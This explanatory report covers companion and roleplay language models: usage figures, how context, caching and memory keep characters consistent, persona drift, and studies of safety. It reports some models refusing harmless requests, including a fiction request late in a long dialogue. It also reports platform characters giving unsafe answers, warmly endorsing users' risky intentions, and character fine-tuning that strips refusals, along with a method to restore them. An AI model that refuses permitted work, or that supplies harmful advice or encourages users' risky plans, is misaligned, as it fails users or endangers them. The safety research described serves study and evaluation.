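# Companion and roleplay language models: long context, few content restrictions, and the risks to users

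## What are companion and roleplay models, and who uses them?

Companion and roleplay models are language models that play a character for the user. The character may be a partner or friend who stays the same for years, a figure from a television series, or the narrator of an adventure the user takes part in. The conversation is mostly text and can run to thousands of messages. Many services permit sexual or violent scenes that a general-purpose assistant is more likely to decline. Some people use the models as interactive novels and others use them for company, and the same character can serve both purposes.

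### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a chunk of text, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts at roughly three quarters of an English word. The software around the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

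The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set in two stages. They first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Then they train it to give good answers, and this stage usually includes safety training, which steers the model away from certain kinds of reply. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to write what the user asked for. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of texts, such as dialogue between fictional characters, and it requires access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can only send it requests.

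A model by itself stores nothing between replies, so each time the user writes, the software sends it a description of the character, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and the new message. The model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and a long enough story will exceed it.

### Four kinds of service

The four common ways to get a model to play a character differ mainly in who chooses the model, who writes the character and who decides what the roleplay may include.

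| Kind of service | Example | Who chooses the model | Who writes the character | Who sets the content rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Replika | The company | The company, with adjustments by the user | The company |
| Character platform | Character.AI | The company; on some platforms, the user | Usually another user | The company |
| Chat program with an open-weight model | SillyTavern with a DeepSeek model | The user | The user, or a stranger who shared the character | The user, within the model's training and any host's terms |
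| General assistant | ChatGPT | The company | The user, by asking in the chat | The company |

A companion app gives each user one lasting partner or friend. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, contrasts Replika, where users start a new relationship from scratch, with Character.AI, where people are often already attached to the fictional character they want to talk to. Replika requires a paid subscription for romantic and erotic conversation. Because the company controls the model and the rules, one update can change every user's companion at once.

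On character platforms, users supply the characters. Wei, Zhang and Tyson examined 16 of these platforms in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* and found that a single one can list hundreds of thousands of characters, some drawn from films, anime and real celebrities and others invented by users. The platforms often run models fine-tuned to stay in character and to allow less restricted dialogue, and many sell larger context windows by subscription. Unlike companion apps, they involve a third party, the amateur who wrote the character. The person chatting usually cannot read the character's full definition, because most profiles show only a short description and some tags.

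People who want more control use a chat program such as SillyTavern, which stores characters and conversations but contains no model, so the user has to connect it to one. The simplest way is through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from different developers. The user creates an access key, pastes it into the program and picks a model from a list, and can switch to another at any time. JanitorAI, a character platform, accepts the same kind of connection, so character platforms and chat programs overlap. A user with a good enough computer can also download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no company can see the conversation or end it. Even then, any refusals the developer trained into the model remain until somebody trains them out.

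To roleplay with a general assistant, the user asks it to play a character. The model receives the company's standing instructions along with that request, and the company's rules still apply to the character. Anthropic states in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that its usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content and that the company trains its assistant, Claude, to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay.

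### Roleplay by the token

OpenRouter's records are the best source on people who choose their own model. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic for *State of AI*, a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter runs a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and replies through a Google classifier that labels them by subject. The researchers used these labels and the token counts, and never saw the text.

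Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled on OpenRouter, followed by programming at 15 to 20%. Open-weight models carried about a third of the service's traffic by late 2025, so their roleplay amounted to roughly a sixth of all its traffic. Closed models also handled a large share of roleplay, still serving 42% of roleplay tokens at the end of the period.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the use of open-weight models for roleplay to looser content filters and easier customisation. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and closed models still accounted for about 70% of roleplay in May 2025, which would be odd if filters alone determined people's choice. Price could explain as much. The study places roleplay among the heavily used categories that cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens, and people who spend whole evenings on a story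 have good reason to look for a cheap model.

Across open and closed models together, role-playing games accounted for nearly 60% of roleplay tokens, writers' resources for 15.6% and adult content for 15.4%. The last figure does not measure the share of roleplay that is sexual, because the classifier uses at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which is fewer than 200 words. In a roleplay prompt, those words are likely to come from the character card, the text that defines the character and precedes the conversation each time the model replies. The label therefore describes how a story was set up, and a fantasy adventure that turns explicit in its third hour would still count as a game. The study also errs in the other direction by counting everything the classifier labels "adult" as roleplay, whether or not anyone is playing a character.

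A random 0.25% sample of billions of requests is still very large, so the sample's size matters less than who is in it. OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agreed to it in return for a discount. Those customers are largely developers and enthusiasts, and the subject labels go back only to May 2025. Models that people run at home never appear, and the researchers note that their data undercounts small models, the kind people most often run themselves. The 52% therefore describes one marketplace in the middle and later months of 2025, and can't be generalized to all use of open-weight models, let alone AI use in general.

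Counting tokens also exaggerates the share of use that comes from long conversations. Suppose each exchange in a story, message and reply together, adds 300 tokens. After 40 exchanges the story is 12,000 tokens long. The software sends the whole story so far with every request, so the service counts 300 tokens for the first exchange, 600 for the second, and so on up to 12,000 for the fortieth, for a total of 246,000. Forty unrelated questions of the same length would count as 12,000. Programming sessions are inflated in the same way, often by more, so quick questions are underrepresented relative to both.

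The models people use change quickly. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first, Hy4 flash second and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third. OpenRouter ranks the models in this collection by their total traffic over the past week, for all purposes, so a model that is popular with programmers can lead the roleplay list. DeepSeek's position is at least consistent with how its models were used in 2025, when roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of their use.

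### The much smaller shares on general assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic published counts in 2025, and both found little roleplay. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and two universities, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Games and role play accounted for 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Anthropic began with about 4.5 million Claude conversations and labelled 2.9% of them "affective", meaning that the person came with an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

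Part of the gap comes from definitions. OpenAI's classifier has a separate category for fiction, which it groups under writing. Anthropic removed stories and fictional dialogues before counting, then kept only roleplay conversations in which the person had sent at least four messages. These steps could have excluded much of what OpenRouter would label as roleplay. The units also differ. The ChatGPT researchers drew one message from each sampled conversation, so a chat of two hundred turns was no more likely to be selected than a chat of two, whereas on OpenRouter the longer chat would count for far more.

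The rest of the gap is probably real and comes from different people using different products. Both companies left out minors, and the ChatGPT sample also excludes deleted conversations and people who had opted out of sharing their data for training. Intimate chats may well be overrepresented in those last two groups. A person who wants an explicit story also has little reason to stay with an assistant that keeps refusing to write one. Anthropic attributes its figure for romantic and sexual roleplay to Claude's training, and warns that usage may be very different on platforms built for roleplay.

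ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, the 0.4% of messages that are roleplay come to about 10 million a day, and the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection come to about 50 million. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic count, which found that about 6% of one million conversations sought personal advice. Most of those were about health, careers, relationships and money, and asking whether to take a job is different from using a model as a companion.

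### How many people use companions

Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots for companionship, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. The most careful recent US figure comes from a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran in February 2026 and weighted to represent all US adults. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% of adults ever use chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 25% for fun or entertainment. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so the 4% is roughly one chatbot user in twelve. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that one in five adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support, and that men and women are equally likely to use them for companionship.

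In September, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) put the share of American adult internet users who have significant social or emotional interactions with AI far higher, at 27%. The university counted people who confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, ask them for advice on important matters or rehearse difficult situations with them. Only a third of this group, or about 9% of adult internet users, regard the chatbot as a friend. That is closer to Pew's figure, though still double it, and someone may well call a chatbot a friend without saying that they use it "for companionship".

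A Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 found that 47% had used chatbots for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The newest international survey, by Gallup, questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion, a broader category than having a steady AI partner or friend. In most countries, the most common rating for the quality of that companionship was medium. Almost half of the Australians who had such a companion rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

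None of these questions distinguishes people who use chatbots for fiction from people who use them for company. An adult who spends every evening roleplaying a fantasy epic could truthfully answer "fun" and not be counted under companionship. The surveys suggest that specialised services reach far fewer people than general assistants. In Pew's figures for teenagers, which Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* summarises, 59% had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI.

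Even so, the specialised services are large. Bhat cites 28.75 million monthly users of the Character.AI app worldwide in early 2025. Wei and colleagues list 102.8 million monthly visits for JanitorAI and 34.4 million for SpicyChat. Visit counts overstate the number of users, since someone who opens JanitorAI twice a day makes about sixty visits a month.

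## How does a model keep a character consistent over a long story?

A standard model stores nothing between replies, so a character's consistency over a long story depends on which text the software sends each time and how well the model uses that text when it is long.

### What the model receives for each reply

When the user presses send, the software puts together one long text, the prompt, usually in roughly this order:

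1. The system prompt gives standing instructions, such as to stay in character and to leave the user's lines to the user.
2. The character card describes the character's personality and situation, often with some sample dialogue.
3. Lorebook entries supply facts about people, places and past events that have just come up.
4. A summary covers events too old to send in full.
5. The recent messages follow word for word, ending with the user's latest.

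The model writes its reply, the software saves it, and the next message starts the process again. Users can therefore change the story's past by editing the saved chat. If someone removes a duel from yesterday's chat, the model has no other record of it.

A fantasy world may have fifty named places, but most scenes need only two or three of them, so a lorebook saves space by inserting entries only when their keywords come up. According to *World Info*, SillyTavern's manual page on lorebooks, whoever writes an entry chooses its keywords. Before each reply, the program searches the last few messages for those words and inserts the matching entries, up to a token limit. Entries can also trigger one another. If a message mentions only Bessie the cow, but Bessie's entry names Rufus the dog, the program inserts both entries.

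But keyword matching is literal, so a user who writes "your brother" without giving his name won't trigger the brother's entry, and the model may well invent a different brother. SillyTavern can also match entries by similarity of meaning, but according to its manual, nobody can predict exactly which entries this will insert. Character platforms have begun to adopt lorebooks too. Character.AI introduced one in beta in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

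### How much of the story fits, and what it costs

The context window has to hold the reply as well as the prompt. Suppose each message takes 300 tokens (about 225 words), the card and system prompt together take 1,500, the lorebook entries take 500, and the software reserves 400 for the reply. A window of 8,192 tokens then has 5,792 left for the conversation, enough for 19 messages. A window of 131,072 tokens has room for 428 messages, or a little over four days of conversation at 100 messages a day.

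Over those four days, the model reads far more text than the story contains, because it rereads the history for each reply. Half of the 428 messages are replies. The model reads one message before the first reply, three before the second, five before the third, and so on, which adds up to 214², or 45,796 messages. At 300 tokens per message, that is about 13.7 million tokens of history for a 128,400-token story. At $0.73 per million tokens, the median price in OpenRouter's 2025 study, the history alone would cost about $10.

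Providers avoid most of this repeated work by caching. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so if a new request begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the provider can reuse the stored numbers and compute only the new part. In this example, the new part is the character's last message and the user's answer, which total 600 tokens per reply.

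OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says caching can cut the cost of input by up to 90% and the wait for the first token by up to 80%. With the full discount, the history in the example would cost about $1.10 instead of $10. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the stored numbers expire after five minutes by default, and each use restarts the clock, so a user who stops for dinner normally pays for the model to read the whole history again. On a home computer, caching saves time. According to AMD, the wait grows with the conversation when the software doesn't cache and stays nearly constant when it does.

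When early text changes, the model can't reuse the cached keys and values for anything after it, because they were computed from the old text. If the user alters one word of the card, the model has to process the whole conversation again. The same happens if the program inserts a lorebook entry above the chat history, but inserting it a few messages from the end leaves nearly all of the cache usable.

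Caching works worst when the context window is full and the software drops the oldest message to make room for each new one. The text immediately after the character card then changes every time, so the model has to process about 128,000 tokens for each reply instead of 600. The software can instead drop a large block at once. Removing 100 messages leaves room for another 50 exchanges, during which the cache works normally. Summaries need the same care because, as OpenAI notes, replacing earlier conversation with a condensed version can prevent cache reuse from the first changed token onward.

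Storing keys and values takes a lot of memory:

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are units that work in parallel within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each head stores per token. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes for every token. A full window of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB for one conversation (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 15 GiB at the same precision, so a long story can double the memory a home user's machine needs.

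| Context window (tokens) | Messages that fit | Time at 100 messages a day | Memory for keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 19 | Less than a day | 1 GiB |
| 131,072 | 428 | About 4 days | 16 GiB |
| 1,000,000 | 3,325 | About 33 days | 122 GiB |

Companies that serve millions of long chats try to reduce each factor in the formula. Character.AI stores each number in one byte instead of two, which halves the total, and its Kaiju models share stored keys and values, which reduces it further. AI News reports that the company can reuse stored text for 95% of requests.

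### What summaries and retrieval lose

Even a million-token context window holds only about a month of this story. Six months at the same pace come to 18,000 messages, or 5.4 million tokens, so a long-running companion needs a way to send the model only part of the history.

One way is for the software to replace older messages in the prompt with a summary written by a model. *ANIMASK* (2026), a system for simulated story worlds, summarises a character's recent experiences in one first-person note before each quiet stretch of the story, and includes the latest eight notes in every later prompt.

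A summary keeps the outline of the plot but loses the wording, the jokes and whatever seemed unimportant at the time, which may be just what someone attached to a companion wants it to remember. A mistake in the summary also affects every later reply, for example if it records that a character forgave her brother when she only promised to think about it. Even if a 200-token summary of every 20 messages shrinks the text thirtyfold, six months of summaries come to 180,000 tokens, more than the 131,072-token window holds. The software then has to summarise the summaries, losing more detail each time.

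The other way is retrieval, in which the software stores the old messages in full and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sends the model the few passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current conversation. This preserves the original wording, but only of passages that resemble what the user has just written. If a user writes that it has been a bad day, the search may return messages about other bad days and miss the one that mentioned tomorrow's job interview. The excerpts also contain little about what happened between them.

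*BOOKMARKS* (2026) tries to get around both limits by searching the whole preceding story for information relevant to the current scene, and saving checkpoints so that later searches needn't start from the beginning. Accuracy on its reasoning test rose from 39.4% with the best existing method to 45.4%, but the system still got more than half of the answers wrong.

A memory system can also give a character information it shouldn't have. In a detective story, a search for "knife" may retrieve the murder scene for a character who wasn't there. The system in *Staying In Character* (2026) limits retrieval to facts the character could know, and it did better than the methods it was compared with on questions about eight novels. The study didn't specifically test detective plots that depend on characters knowing different things, or stories with unreliable narrators.

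### Do models use the whole of a long text?

A fact can fit in the context window and still have no effect on the reply. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models by giving them a question and 20 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varying that passage's position. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the answer came tenth. The input was only about 3,000 tokens long, and a version of the model with a window four times as large did no better.

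If roleplay worked the same way, the card at the top would be in the best position and the middle of the story in the worst. But in *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the most recent text, and on long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more reliably than one at the very start, where the card would be. Both studies asked for isolated facts and tested models that have long since been replaced. These percentages don't describe current models, but the position effect is a good reason to test those models on long stories.

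### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned character during a long conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different instructions, such as answering in French or being joyful. At each round, they substituted a test question for the partner's message and scored the answer with a short program, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. In a roleplay, this drift would make a gruff character start to sound like the cheerful person it is talking to.

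Li and colleagues suspected the cause was attention. To produce a token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, and in each attention head these weights add up to one. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 1,500-token card would receive about a fifth of it after 19 messages and about 1% after 428. But in a smaller Llama 2 model, the share that went to the system prompt stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Boosting attention to the system prompt helped the model follow it, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

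*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study for long roleplay. The researchers assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran dialogues of 102 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions, and in others the user asked for everyday help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers then cut each dialogue off at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. The longest dialogues ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens depending on the model, well within the context window, so the character's description remained in context throughout.

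The models' replies still became less faithful to their characters. In the everyday-help dialogues the decline was measurable by round 7 and never reversed, while in the interviews it became statistically clear only in the final rounds. The models drifted back towards their default behaviour. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model with no character assigned, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. Larger models stayed in character better, but they also drifted significantly.

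The models' safety changed along with their fidelity to the character. At the start, models playing a character answered more harmful questions than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless ones. As the dialogues went on, they refused more harmful questions, until they refused about as many as they would without a character. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless questions. Google's Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped with staging a massacre for a TV show, but after 102 rounds it refused, even for fiction. A horror writer would see that refusal as a break in character. The test questions were single and blunt, so they show little about how a character would reply to a user in crisis late in a long chat.

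The interviews are closer to roleplay, and their results are fairly encouraging. A story that involves the character in every scene gives the model constant reminders of who it is playing. But the user's lines in the interviews followed a fixed script and didn't respond to what the character said. Another model did most of the scoring, and its agreement with a human rater was good but far from perfect.

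Newer models still drift, sometimes quickly. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them written by the student. Four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, on a total scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four.

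Leins and colleagues also tried several ways to slow the decline. Resending the full description slowed it by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22 to 27%. Sending the reminders only when the score had dropped made no clear difference compared with sending them on a fixed schedule. The most effective method slowed the decline by 87%. It used a separate model to compare recent messages with the original behaviour and write a specific correction.

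That last figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the correcting model received the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success. The researchers also had no real student for comparison. A person with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation moved on from the day's difficulties, so some of the drop may be natural.

The average score held roughly steady over stretches just after the model received the description again, and dropped by about five points over stretches without it. In SillyTavern, a user can get a similar effect with a permanent lorebook entry placed a few messages from the end, which repeats the essentials for every reply and leaves most of the cache usable. Reminders won't stop drift altogether, and going from three to five helped only slightly.

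A model can also drift away from its default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used simulated conversations of up to 15 turns to measure how far a model's internal activity moved from that persona. The activity stayed close to it during coding and writing, but moved well away when the user was working through emotional problems or asking about AI self-awareness, which are both common subjects with a companion.

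These experiments suggest that the model shifts towards whatever manner the recent conversation invites. It acts more like an assistant when asked for recipes and less like one in emotional conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models on long coding sessions, found that condensing the conversation did not reliably reset drift.

### Remembering a fact and acting on it

Drift concerns who the character is, while memory tests measure whether it uses what has happened. These tests have grown very long. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the LongMemEval benchmark uses histories of about 115,000 tokens, which would fit in a large context window, while BEAM extends to 10 million, or about eleven months at 100 messages a day. Both mainly test whether a model can answer questions about the past. Users seldom ask a companion such questions, but they do expect it to behave as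 if it remembers what happened.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, tested both abilities. They took personalities and relationship patterns from a month of real conversations between users and characters, and used them to generate new dialogues totalling 4,617 turns. The test had 511 direct questions about the dialogue history and 310 situations in which a good reply would draw on that history unprompted. In these situations, a reply could succeed by keeping a distance the user had once asked for, but not by offering general sympathy. The same DeepSeek model wrote all the replies, and only the memory system changed.

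| What the model received | Questions answered correctly | Situations in which the reply used the history |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 9% |
| Memories chosen by Mem0 | 71% | 29% |
| Memories chosen by SimpleMem | 73% | 34% |
| Memories chosen by A-Mem | 73% | 35% |
| Memories and guidance from MindMem, the researchers' own system | 83% | 59% |
| The correct memories, supplied directly | 97% | 51% |

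The last row matters most. Given the right memories, the model could answer almost any question about them, but it used them in only half of the situations that called for them. It did worst with personal preferences, failing in 28 of 35 cases. Better search alone therefore won't make a companion act on what users have told it.

MindMem keeps notes on 40 aspects of the character, the user and their relationship, and links each note to the original passages. Before every reply, a small model reads the notes, infers what the user may need and selects passages to inform the reply. In one example, a user who once asked to be left alone when upset writes that they feel low. A similarity search would find the old request, and the character would withdraw. MindMem also has a note about an interview the user has been dreading, so the character asks about that instead. Selecting the passages this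 way usually takes under two seconds.

MindMem outperformed supplying the correct memories alone because it also sent the model an interpretation of the situation. This could plausibly improve a companion, though a wrong guess about someone's feelings could do more harm than a forgotten fact. The researchers built both the system and the test, and the model that judged the replies agreed with human raters on 80% of a small sample of these situations. MindMem's lead of 24 percentage points over the next best system is probably real, but the differences among the other three systems are too small to rank them.

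A model can also stick too closely to its character card. A card that describes two characters as enemies is out of date once they have married, and a test that compares every reply with the original card would penalise the model for following the plot. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids this problem by having the model write a character's next line given the state of the story so far. Its material comes from *Friends*, *Star Trek*, *Harry Potter* and other sources. *ANIMASK* is designed to handle the same problem by keeping the card fixed but letting the character's current goal change with events.

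Developers can also train for consistency directly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax generates long roleplays between models and scores them for faults such as logical errors and breaks of character. MiniMax then trains its models partly on feedback from people who use its products. It reports that the scores strongly correlate with user engagement, which makes them commercially useful but doesn't show that the stories are more consistent. Training a model to avoid breaks of character may also make it less likely to refuse requests, because a refusal in the assistant's own voice is such a break.

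## How much less do roleplay models refuse, and why?

Characters on the large platforms give harmful answers several times as often as general-purpose models do. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 questions to characters on each of 16 platforms and found that, on average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions. The gap could come from the rules each provider chooses, from fine-tuning on character dialogue, or just from playing a role. The platform study can't separate these causes because the general-purpose models weren't playing characters, but laboratory experiments are better able to do so.

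### How the platform study worked

The questions come from SALAD-Bench, a publicly available safety test with 16 categories, including toxic language, adult content, fraud and illegal activities. On each platform, the researchers chose 100 of the most popular characters and 100 others at random. They divided the 5,000 questions among the popular characters, 50 each, and did the same with the random ones. Across all platforms, this produced 160,000 answers from 3,200 characters.

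The researchers started a new chat for each question and sent the question twice in a row, because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes. A language model called MD-Judge rated each pair of replies from 1 to 5, and 3 or above counted as unsafe. MD-Judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 85% of 500 answers. It was about as likely to flag a safe answer as to miss an unsafe one, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

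The judge could still miss subtler harm. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit. The models could detect explicit harm effectively but had trouble with implicit harm, which is probably more common between a user and a companion.

Some platforms let certain characters produce adult content. For those characters, Wei and colleagues did not count explicit answers to adult-content questions as unsafe. This scoring exception affects only one of the 16 categories and barely changes the totals. Characters that were supposed to avoid adult content still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions in that category.

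A model can answer safely without refusing, so the researchers also counted how many of the safe answers were refusals. Most platforms had lower shares than most of the general-purpose models. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest share, at 40%, and JanitorAI had the highest of any platform, at 28%. But two of Meta's Llama models were below 10%, and they answered fewer than a quarter of the questions unsafely. Most of their safe answers responded to the question in a harmless way. That is encouraging for roleplay, because a character can often deflect a request without breaking the story.

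The refusal count is rough, though, because it relied on a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method would miss a refusal if a model playing a pirate laughed off a question about fraud, and it might wrongly count the pirate's apology for sinking a ship as a refusal.

### Which characters were less safe

Wei and colleagues used a language model to label each character's personality, occupation and relationship to the user. They then compared each character's share of unsafe answers with the average for its platform.

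| Type of character | Difference from the platform's average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Villains, criminals, sex workers | More than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
| Enemy of the user | +8 |
| Friend of the user | −4 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |
| Child | −10 |

A reader of novels would expect most of this, but would find it less obvious why a villain also gives more real-world criminal advice. The researchers consider that a failure of the platforms. Race made almost no difference. The low figure for child characters may partly reflect platform rules, which don't allow these characters to be adult-rated.

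The differences between characters are small compared with the gap between platforms and general-purpose models. If a platform's characters answer 65% of the questions unsafely on average, its humble characters still do so about 55% of the time, three times the rate of the general-purpose models. Villainous characters therefore can't be the main explanation. Most of the gap must come from something that nearly all the characters share, such as the underlying model, the platform's rules or playing a role at all.

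The researchers also trained a classifier to pick out the less safe characters from these labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged characters that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe characters that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that caught 81% of the unsafe characters, and was right about 81% of those it flagged, would score 0.81. If half of the characters were unsafe, flagging every character would score 0.67. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers left out characters that were only moderately worse than average. For single categories of harm, the best scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. Such a classifier may be good enough to warn a user or prompt a second look at a new character, but its flags would be a poor basis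 for removing one.

### What the 65.1% leaves out

All 5,000 questions came from the part of SALAD-Bench reworded to make harmful answers more likely, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of what characters write is harmful. Few people ask a character like an elf princess about financial fraud, especially in their first message. The score is also a poor measure of severity, since an insult from a villain and usable advice on committing a crime can both count as unsafe. Wei and colleagues write that a world of inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and that they don't want to eliminate every unsafe conversation.

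Because each question opened a new chat, the study can't show what happens after months with the same character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested multi-turn conversations on Character.AI, using nine simulated users in 25 scenarios, and 35.7% of the character's replies were harmful. The questions and scoring were different, so this figure can't be compared with the 65.1%. Harmful replies were most frequent when the character warmly supported a user who had expressed a risky intention or a harmful belief. Open hostility accounted for much less of the harm.

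### The provider's rules

Joyland's characters answered about 80% of the questions unsafely, while LoveScape's answered just under 39% of the same questions unsafely. Some of the difference may come from the characters each platform offers, but its size suggests that a provider's choice of model, instructions and filters matters a great deal.

Permission for sexual content doesn't explain the ranking. LoveScape and Botify AI both permit it, yet both had lower rates of unsafe answers than Character.AI, which does not, and the order is the same without the allowance for adult characters. A company can apparently let adults write erotica without giving up its other limits, though many don't manage to. On all nine platforms with both adult and non-adult characters, the adult ones gave more unsafe answers overall, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Wei and colleagues suspect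 that tuning a model for sexual content weakens its other limits, though adult characters may also more often have cruel or domineering personalities.

Platforms may have a commercial reason for loose rules. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was significant on eight and reached up to 10 points. The researchers infer that strict rules might drive users away. That's reasonable, but the data would look the same if people preferred dramatic characters and didn't care how they answered questions about fraud.

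Outside the platforms, some people circulate open-weight models that they have altered to refuse less.

### Fine-tuning on character dialogue

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, each on the dialogue of a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of 520 harmful requests, while the fine-tuned copies refused 74.8% on average.

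Refusal rates depended heavily on the character. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking copy refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine copy 94%.

Earlier research found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training text is harmless. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a copy on ordinary text for comparison, so some of the average loss may have nothing to do with roleplay. But the content of the dialogue probably matters too, since the same kind of training produced a 70-point difference between Krueger and Queen Catherine.

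The researchers then tried to prevent the loss with a method they call SaRFT, for safety-aware role-play fine-tuning. It begins by looking for training examples that might weaken the model's safety. For each example, it compares how probable the answer is under three conditions: with no special instructions, with the character's profile, and with the profile plus instructions to be unsafe. This gives two scores:

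role score = log (probability with the profile ÷ probability with no instructions)

unsafety score = log (probability with the profile and unsafe instructions ÷ probability with no instructions)

If the profile makes an answer four times as likely and the unsafe instructions make it eight times as likely, the unsafety score is higher, so SaRFT marks the example as risky. It marked 40% of Krueger's examples and 20% of Hawking's. The model trains on all the examples, but a penalty keeps its predictions on the risky ones close to those of the original model.

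Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten characters and three models. The refusal rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals before training | After ordinary character training | After SaRFT | Role-play score: before, ordinary, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 21.5, 26.6, 26.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 18.8, 26.4, 26.3 |
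| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 19.9, 28.6, 28.7 |

SaRFT restored between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals, and role-play scores stayed about the same. Most of the benefit came from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. Applying it to random examples instead of the risky ones still raised Llama's refusals from 73% to 83%. Another method, which changes how the finished model picks its words, restored nearly all of the refusals but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play.

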